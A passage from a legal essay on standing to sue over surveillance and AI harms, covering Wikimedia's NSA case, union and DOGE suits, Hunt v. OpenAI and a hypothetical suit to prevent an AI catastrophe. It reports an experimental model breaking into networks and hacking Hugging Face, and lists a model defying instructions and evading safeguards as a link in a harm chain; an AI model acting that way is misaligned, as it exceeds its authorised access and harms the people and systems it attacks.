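Rushing's reading of the sentence is more natural. But at this stage Wikimedia only had to show that a reasonable jury could side with it, and Bradner's account of the engineering makes Diaz's inference at least reasonable. (Diaz did not rely on the disputed part of that account, which the district judge had excluded.) Judge Diana Gribbon Motz agreed with Diaz, so Wikimedia won on standing by two votes to one.

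Wikimedia's other theories failed. It had spent money on protecting its communications, but under *Clapper* spending could not substitute for a real threat, and the district judge had noted that some of the measures began years before Wikimedia knew about Upstream. Wikimedia also pointed to a drop in readers of certain Wikipedia pages. The district judge doubted that the drop had lasted, and saw no way to separate the effect of Upstream from that of news coverage about NSA surveillance in general.

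### Why Wikimedia still lost

The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. Its modern form comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force bomber crash sought documents about the accident. If a judge accepts that something is a state secret, nobody can use it as evidence, however much the plaintiff needs it, and sometimes the whole case has to end.

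Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, claimed the privilege over seven categories of information about Upstream, including whom it monitored, where it operated and how much it collected. Wikimedia argued that Congress had provided another way to handle such secrets in a section of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that requires judges to examine surveillance records in private in certain circumstances. Diaz and Rushing held that the section applies only when the government tries to use surveillance evidence against someone, so Wikimedia could not use it to obtain evidence for its own suit.

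Diaz then concluded that the case could not continue because any real defence would reveal how and where Upstream worked. Without that defence, a trial would treat Wikimedia's evidence as complete. Motz objected that the government had offered only "far-fetched hypotheticals", which were too little to justify ending the case. A judge, Motz argued, could check privately whether the NSA filtered traffic before copying it, without learning its targets or the locations of its equipment. Diaz answered that the government offered only hypotheticals because the truth was secret.

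Diaz and Rushing agreed that the suit should end but for different reasons, Diaz because of state secrets and Rushing because of weak evidence. Motz would have waited for the Supreme Court, which was about to consider the same section of the Act. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the section does not displace the state secrets privilege. In February 2023 it declined to hear Wikimedia's appeal, and no court ever decided whether Upstream was constitutional.

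Motz's objection is partly persuasive. Whether the NSA filters messages before copying them is a narrow question that a judge could answer by reading one technical description. But a ruling for either side would reveal the answer, which may help a foreign intelligence service route its messages around the filter. Alito had raised a similar worry in *Clapper* about terrorists suing to find out whether they are being monitored. The privilege protects exactly the facts plaintiffs need to establish standing, and it can defeat their case even after they have found enough public evidence of standing.

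### Surveillance that officials announce

A government that wants to use surveillance to discourage speech has to tell people that it is watching. On 6 March 2025 the State Department launched "Catch and Revoke" to cancel the visas of students it accused of "pro-Hamas" activity, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*. Later that month it told consular officers to review the social media of all student-visa applicants. In September it told them to take "appropriate action" over noncitizens' comments on the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk.

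The United Automobile Workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers sued the State Department and the immigration agencies in October 2025. The unions' *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges a programme "to surveil, intimidate, and silence" noncitizens who are lawfully in the country and hold views the government dislikes. Lisa Femia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the unions, told Legal Reader that agencies were using "automated and AI tools" to review speech on a scale human reviewers could not manage.

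The unions say that the programme has harmed hundreds of their members. In union surveys, members reported changing their social media activity, mainly posts about Israel and Palestine or posts criticising the Trump administration. The unions also describe the experiences of 23 anonymous people. One, who was worried about a citizenship application, made one social media account private and deleted another.

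In *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, the government's lawyers, Clayton and Jude (2026), argued that almost none of this established standing. They said the unions had not named a member whom the government was monitoring, and that no particular person could reasonably see officials' remarks about watching "everyone" as a personal threat. They also argued that the unions' claim that the government monitored all visa holders by August 2025 was hard to reconcile with the claim that it extended the checks to more types of visa that December. Twelve of the anonymous members expected to apply for visas or other immigration benefits, but none had an application pending, and some gave no date. The lawyers also pointed out that some members had become more active in their unions because of the alleged programme.

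The unions responded in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (Hasan, Poirot and colleagues, 2026). They mainly argued that the government had misdescribed the case as one about future punishment, when they had alleged that surveillance and threats were already harming members. They said the government could not defeat that allegation at this stage by denying it without evidence. They added that the government now reviewed the social media of everyone who applied to renew a visa or obtain another immigration benefit, so members who applied would certainly face the review.

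A week after the unions filed that brief, the Supreme Court gave them a new argument with its unanimous decision in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* on 29 April 2026. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed personal information about donors to an anti-abortion charity, but no court had yet enforced the subpoena. The justices held that the demand itself was an injury because it would deter people from giving (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, 2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that such demands can chill association even if only government officials will see the names (Mother Jones, *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers*, 2026).

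The unions told the judge within days that *First Choice* supported them. Clayton and Jude replied that the case supported the government, because the charity had itself been subpoenaed. Gorsuch had contrasted the charity's position with that of the plaintiffs in *Laird v. Tatum*, the 1972 Army case, who complained only that a programme existed.

*First Choice* helps the unions on timing, because it confirms that a threat to speech can cause an injury before anyone carries it out. It does not help them show that the government has threatened any particular member. For that, the compulsory review of applications is better evidence than officials' speeches, since a member who applies knows that the review covers them. The unions are also in a much better position than McKay was, because they can quote officials describing what the government is doing and name people who lost visas. McKay had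 to infer from the government's motives what it might be doing in secret.

On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case (EFF, 2026). The government had argued only that the court lacked jurisdiction, so he must have accepted that the unions had alleged standing on at least one of their theories. But Wikimedia also won at this stage in 2017. The unions have not yet had to prove that the programme exists in the form they describe, that AI tools play the part they allege, or that any member stopped posting because of it.

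### When access is already the harm

A third group of plaintiffs challenged access that had already been granted, so they did not need to predict anything. In early 2025 the Social Security Administration gave staff of the US DOGE Service, a new body set up to make government technology more efficient, access to records containing people's bank details, tax information and medical histories. Organisations representing seven million people sued. They claimed that DOGE staff had no legal right to see the data, and did not initially claim that anyone had misused or leaked it.

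The full Fourth Circuit held, nine to six, in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026) that this was enough for standing. Judge Toby Heytens compared it to intrusion upon seclusion, a long-established wrong that covers opening someone's post or going through their wallet, whether or not the intruder tells anyone what they find. He imagined a psychiatrist who hands a patient's private journal to the office janitor. The patient is injured when the janitor reads it, even though other people in the office were allowed to read it.

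The comparison to intrusion avoids the problem that defeated most of the class in *TransUnion*. Those plaintiffs compared their injury to defamation, which requires someone to publish the statement, but the false terrorist flags on them had stayed in the credit agency's files. Judge Julius Richardson thought the comparison to intrusion failed too. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* reported his argument that the harm in intrusion comes from knowing that someone is snooping on you in particular, whereas these plaintiffs objected to "generalized access to a vast database". Heytens replied that most of the relevant examples in the standard legal summary of intrusion never mention whether the victim knew about it, and that invading millions of people's privacy is not better than invading one person's.

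Heytens is more convincing about whether a victim must know about an intrusion than about scale. A burglar trespasses even if the owner is away. But someone who can open a database has not necessarily read a particular person's row in it, whereas the janitor in Heytens's example did read the journal.

The organisations won on standing but lost their temporary order against DOGE. To keep it, they had to show that they would probably suffer harm that no later remedy could repair. Heytens, now writing for only three judges, thought they had not, because money damages or an order to destroy the data might be adequate. The six judges who had disagreed with him about standing also voted to end the order, chiefly because the Supreme Court had already suspended it during the appeal. Heytens considered only the evidence the district judge had when she issued the order. After the appeal was argued,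 the government admitted that DOGE staff had used an unauthorised outside server to share Social Security data and might have agreed to give some to a political group looking for voter fraud. The district judge can consider those admissions when the case resumes.

The court also rejected reasoning that resembles Alito's chain in *Clapper*. An earlier panel had suggested that if plaintiffs must win on five independent issues and have a 75 per cent chance on each, a judge should multiply the chances, which gives about 24 per cent. The full court objected that the panel had never said what makes issues independent, and doubted that judges can usefully tell a 75 per cent chance from 70 or 80. The court was discussing legal arguments, not predictions about surveillance, but both objections apply equally to a chain of future events.

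### What AI does to Clapper's chain

The first link in that chain was that the government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts. This was uncertain partly because agencies did not have enough staff to listen to everyone. Software that can read and classify millions of posts removes much of that constraint. If an agency screens everyone in a group, a member no longer has to show why officials would choose them.

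When the government screens people's own public posts, other links in the Clapper chain also become less of an obstacle to standing. The agency does not need the surveillance court's approval, it will probably succeed in collecting posts that anyone can read, and the plaintiff is certain to be a party to their own posts. But the second link, which concerns the legal authority the government uses, remains as much of an obstacle as before. In the unions' case, the government argues that plaintiffs must show standing separately for each claim and each agency, and a person who loses a visa may not know whose software flagged them, or whether software was involved.

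Most of this does not depend on AI. Upstream's software already scanned enormous numbers of messages, but it looked for addresses and phone numbers. A language model could look for opinions, which makes mass screening far more useful to a government that objects to what people say. Mass screening also raises the question of whether a person is injured when a machine reads their messages and discards them. The Fourth Circuit treated the NSA's copying and review of Wikimedia's messages as an injury without asking whether a human ever saw them. Richardson supports the opposite conclusion, because the more people a system examines, the easier it is to say that it singles out none of them.

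However, a plaintiff cannot show that an agency screens everyone merely by showing that it could. Wikimedia's eight co-plaintiffs lost because they reasoned from what the NSA would want to do, and a plaintiff who reasons from what an AI system can do makes much the same mistake. A published contract helps only a little, because it does not show whose data has been examined. Immigration and Customs Enforcement agreed in April 2025 to pay Palantir, a data-analysis company, $30 million for a surveillance platform called ImmigrationOS, but a person cannot learn from that agreement whether the platform has examined their posts. To challenge a secret programme, a plaintiff would need an official disclosure about whose data the system reads, and would then have to persuade a judge that the government could answer the claim without revealing state secrets.

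## Can anyone sue over AI harms that have not happened yet?

Federal judges have so far dismissed lawsuits over the general dangers of AI because the plaintiffs could not show that they would soon suffer a particular harm. Suits over a threat from one identified person, or over harm that has already happened, have gone further. Many of those are in state courts, where Article III's standing requirements do not apply.

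### Keeping ChatGPT out of Hawaii

In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety campaigner, asked a federal court to stop OpenAI from offering its products in Hawaii until it could show that it had "comprehensive safety measures". He wrote in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he had spent two years trying to get safety bills through the state legislature, but they had died early. Among other things, he wanted OpenAI to restore a pledge to devote 20 per cent of its resources to safety research. He represented himself and brought state-law claims including public nuisance, defective design and failure to warn.

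Judge Jill Otake of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* for lack of standing in September 2025. She applied Clapper's requirement that a threatened injury be certainly impending. Hunt had written that professional jobs in Hawaii "could" face disruption, that tourism faced "potential" disruption, and that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture. Otake quoted eight such allegations, emphasised the hedging word in each, and concluded that they all depended on what Justice Alito had called in Clapper a "highly attenuated chain of possibilities".

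A complaint should not fail only because it hedges. An honest forecaster writes "could", and changing it to "will" without new facts would not have helped Hunt. Otake also did not mention the looser substantial risk standard, but Hunt would probably have failed under that standard too, because he described risks to the state's economy and culture rather than to himself.

Hunt argued that he had a personal stake because he had specialised knowledge of AI safety and had campaigned on it for years. He said that Hawaii's Supreme Court treats expertise and long involvement as enough. Otake answered that a federal court must apply the stricter federal test. She cited *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), in which the Ninth Circuit told a plaintiff that his "computer expertise" gave him no special right to sue. Johnson, whose fear was similar to Hunt's, was challenging the government's alleged readiness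 to launch nuclear missiles on a computer's warning. The rule seems right, because expertise can help to prove that a danger is real but does not make experts more exposed to it than their neighbours.

Redressability was another problem. OpenAI pointed out that an order against it would leave other companies' AI systems available in Hawaii. Hunt replied that OpenAI dominated the market, and that under *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) a court can act against a major contributor to a problem even when others remain. In that case, the Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, although nobody knew how much such rules would slow global warming. Otake distinguished the case because Congress had authorised that kind of challenge. When Congress gives people a procedural right, they do not have to meet all the normal standards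 for redressability and immediacy, but Hunt had no such right.

Otake let Hunt amend every claim except one, which concerned duties that only the state government owes. Hunt filed an amended complaint in October 2025 and again asked for an order against OpenAI. On 9 October Otake told the company to respond, according to *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) from Mealey's, a legal news service. OpenAI repeated that possible future harms to Hawaii were not an injury and that barring one company would not cure them, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). Published reports of the case do not mention a ruling on the amended complaint.

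Otake also quoted an earlier case, *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a federal judge in California dismissed a complaint that was partly about AI's risks to humanity. The judge accepted that AI might raise grave concerns, but told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". The passage is about policy grievances in general, so it gives later judges little help in deciding how likely a harm must be before someone can sue over it.

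### What Gemini could have read

In *Thele v. Google* (July 2026), a federal court in Northern California held that users lacked standing to bring privacy claims over Google's Gemini assistant because they had not identified any personal data that Gemini had accessed or used. The users complained that Google had turned Gemini on by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. They said that it tracked their private communications and "could have" picked up financial, medical or employment details. Wen (2026), a lawyer at a firm that defends companies against such claims, concludes that plaintiffs must allege what an AI tool did, not just what it could do.

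The users also wanted an injunction. The court refused because they could remove any future risk by disabling the feature. That reasoning works for a Gmail user whose switch works, but it would not apply to someone who writes to Gmail users and has no control over their settings. The ruling on past access is harder for plaintiffs to overcome, since Google knows what Gemini processed and plaintiffs mostly do not. They may be able to overcome it by alleging how the product works, since an assistant has to read the messages in an inbox to summarise them. Wikimedia took this approach when it challenged the NSA's surveillance of internet cables.

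In *Ambriz v. Google* (February 2025), the plaintiffs claimed that Google's AI tools had transcribed their phone calls in breach of the California Invasion of Privacy Act. A judge in the same district let the case continue because Google was capable of using the calls to train its models, whether or not it had done so. Aiello's *The Collapse of Capability Theory* argues that this reasoning is likely to conflict with the Ninth Circuit's ruling six months later in *Popa v. Microsoft*, which dismissed a suit over routine website tracking for lack of a concrete injury.

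The conflict is smaller than it looks because the judges were answering different questions. *Ambriz* was about what California's statute forbids. A legislature can forbid a company from listening to people's calls if it is able to exploit them, and a plaintiff can then show a breach without proving exploitation. *Popa* was about whether the plaintiff had suffered the kind of injury needed to sue in federal court. The *Ambriz* plaintiffs alleged that Google's software had already transcribed their calls, which is much closer to ordinary eavesdropping than anything the *Thele* plaintiffs could describe. But Aiello is right about a plaintiff who can allege only that a company is able to exploit calls. That person might have a good claim under the statute and still be unable to bring it in federal court.

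### How likely is a chatbot to copy one article?

*Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024) is a rare case in which a judge assessed how likely an AI system was to do something. Two news outlets, Raw Story and AlterNet, said that OpenAI had removed authors' names and other copyright information from their articles before training ChatGPT. They sought both damages for the removal and an injunction. Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024) explains that they based the request for an injunction on earlier versions of ChatGPT, which had produced a good deal of plagiarised text, and argued that the current version would probably reproduce their articles too.

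Judge Colleen McMahon rejected both requests. She held that removing an author's name from an article is not a concrete injury if nobody then distributes the article, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Raw Story Copyright, Training Lawsuit, for Now* (2024). On the injunction, she saw no "substantial risk" that ChatGPT would output the articles word for word. ChatGPT's training data came from so many sources that it was unlikely to copy any particular source (JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets' copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024)).

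McMahon considered the size of the training data but not the number of answers ChatGPT gives. If each answer had a one-in-a-billion chance of reproducing a Raw Story article, ten billion answers would produce ten copies on average. Testing would have to show whether the real chance is anywhere near that, and the outlets' evidence on this point was weak because it concerned older versions of the product. McMahon denied the outlets' request to replead, though JURIST reported that they could file an amended complaint if they could substantiate an injury. By September 2025 the case was on appeal to the Second Circuit, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2025).

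### A hypothetical suit to prevent a catastrophe

In September 2026 the legal news service Law360 asked lawyers whether anyone could sue to stop an AI disaster before it happened. *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* gave the answer "Not So Fast" in its headline. For example, a woman in Honolulu might ask a federal court to stop one developer from training its next model, because she believes the model will cause a catastrophe. Her case would depend on a chain of at least five links.

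| Link in the hypothetical chain | Evidence that would strengthen it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer will soon build a model capable of mass harm | Tests of current models, and the developer's own plans | How soon |
| 2. The model will defy its instructions, or someone will misuse it | Past incidents with similar models | Whether the next model will behave the same way |
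| 3. Safeguards and outside defences will fail | Independent attempts to break them, and internal warnings | Whether defenders will fix the weaknesses in time |
| 4. The result will be a catastrophe and not a contained incident | Studies of particular targets, such as a power grid | Almost everything, since no such catastrophe has happened |
| 5. The plaintiff will be among the victims | Facts about where she lives and what she relies on | Her own exposure, unless the harm reaches everyone |

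Evidence for the second and third links is much better than when Hunt sued. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to several computer networks and spent days hacking Hugging Face, another AI company, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). A company that fears another break-in could cite the incident, as the states in the census case cited past response rates. But the incident is only indirect evidence of future mass deaths, and the developer would argue, as OpenAI could in *Raw Story*, that the next model is a different product.

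Expert forecasts may help plaintiffs less than one would expect. Hunt cited warnings from AI experts and from OpenAI's own leaders, but those warnings concern humanity, and a plaintiff has to show the probability that one defendant will harm her. Suppose a judge accepts a forecast of a 10 per cent chance, within ten years, of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten. If everyone runs the same risk, the plaintiff's chance of dying in it is 1 per cent. If five developers are equally likely to cause it, the risk she can trace to the one she sued is 0.2 per cent. The Fourth Circuit thought 33 per cent too low for the veterans whose records disappeared. Forecasts would be most useful for showing that the first link is close, because imminence is partly about timing, and developers' plans are fairly good evidence of timing.

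If the harm is human extinction, the fifth link is certain and the plaintiff's own risk is the full 10 per cent. Her difficulty is then that everyone else shares the injury. The Supreme Court has said that an injury can be concrete and personal even if many people suffer it, and the Fourth Circuit let organisations sue on behalf of seven million people whose Social Security records DOGE could see. A plaintiff's own death is as personal as an injury can be. Otake faulted Hunt for not showing how AI would affect him differently from other residents, which goes too far because it suggests that a universal harm could never qualify. Article III does exclude a complaint that the government or a company is behaving badly towards the public in general, and Hunt's complaint was mostly of that kind.

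Other developers are an obstacle that is harder to overcome. Suppose that each of the five independently has a 2 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe. The total risk is about 9.6 per cent, and permanently stopping one developer reduces it to about 7.8 per cent. Under the reasoning of *Massachusetts*, that reduction might be enough. But if the stopped company's customers, investors and engineers move to its rivals, the rivals may speed up, and the reduction could shrink or vanish. The plaintiff would therefore need evidence about how the industry would respond. She would also need a wider order than Hunt's, because keeping a model out of Hawaii does not protect Hawaii from a model running in California.

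### Other ways into court

Once harm has occurred, plaintiffs no longer have to show that it is imminent. In April 2026 a federal judge let the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself continue its suit over ChatGPT's alleged part in the deaths, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). The argument at that stage was about whether a parallel state court case would resolve the dispute, not about standing. Such suits may still prevent future harm, because a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to be careful. That incentive weakens when the possible damage exceeds the value of everything the company owns.

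Congress could also create rights that people can enforce before a disaster, such as a right to demand a safety review before a developer releases a model. Under *Massachusetts*, someone with such a right would not have to prove that the review would change the outcome. They would still need the concrete injury that *TransUnion* requires. *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims* (Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues, 2026) advises AI companies to raise that point before the costly exchange of technical evidence. A right to a safety review would help the woman in Honolulu show redressability, but she would still have to show that the model threatened her.

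A state can be a stronger plaintiff than a resident, and *Massachusetts* gave weight to the state's interest in protecting its own territory. But even a government needs evidence of harm. The federal government sued Hawaii to block a planned lawsuit against oil companies, predicting that it would raise energy costs and interfere with foreign policy. In April 2026, a court in Hunt's district held that the federal government had failed on all three elements of standing (Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit* (2026)).

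The states now suing OpenAI have avoided that problem by using their own courts. Florida filed first, in June 2026, claiming that the company had marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks (Fischer, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). Eight more states filed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that OpenAI made false claims about safety, which they support with examples of suicide, violence and bad medical advice. They also cite the Hugging Face hack, and Iowa has a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. These suits are mostly about what OpenAI has already said and done, but they could lead to orders about its future conduct.

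Private plaintiffs can use state courts too, and one has obtained an order against a feared harm. In April 2026, a woman told a California court that ChatGPT had reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026). He had just left a mental health facility, and she expected him to start again. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing in May (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). She could point to a known threat, a record of past conduct and an easy remedy limited to one account, so she might well have had standing in federal court too.

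Hunt could have tried a Hawaii state court, where he believed the law on standing favoured him. OpenAI might then have moved the case to federal court, since the parties came from different states, but to keep it there OpenAI would have had to argue that Hunt had standing. A federal court that finds no standing in such a case sends it back to state court. State courts are not always more generous, though. In March 2026, a Vermont judge refused a man an emergency order, relying on a state standing test that draws on the US Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (Vermont Judiciary, 2026). Even with standing, Hunt could still have lost. OpenAI also argued that public nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), and it could have made that argument in any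 court.

### When waiting may be too late

Hunt's best argument was that some harms leave nobody able to sue afterwards. He wanted precaution before harm appears, "because it may be too late if we wait", and said that neither Congress nor Hawaii's legislature had acted. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, an essay by a non-lawyer, attributes the difficulty to a reluctance in American law to speculate about what might kill people. The law is better at stopping people from repeating roughly what has already killed someone. That approach fails for an unprecedented catastrophe, where the damage would be greatest.

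OpenAI replied that Hunt was asking a judge to weigh the interests of society as a whole, which is a job for elected politicians. Otake did not decide whether that was a separate reason to dismiss the case. It is a reasonable objection to the order Hunt wanted. A judge would have had to choose safety measures for a product with very many users after hearing from only one resident and one company, and not from the people who would lose access. A legislature can consult all of them and regulate every developer at once, including OpenAI's rivals.

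The argument is weaker when legislatures do nothing, although the majority in *Clapper* accepted that there might be some disputes no one could bring to court. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggests that the growing number of suits over past harm may itself push Congress to set standards. The argument is also weaker against a narrow request. A court could order a developer to isolate its test systems before repeating an experiment that had led to a break-in, without deciding how society should manage AI. Hugging Face would be a far better plaintiff than Hunt to seek such an order, but it would have to show that another break-in was likely, because a past injury alone does not entitle anyone to an injunction.
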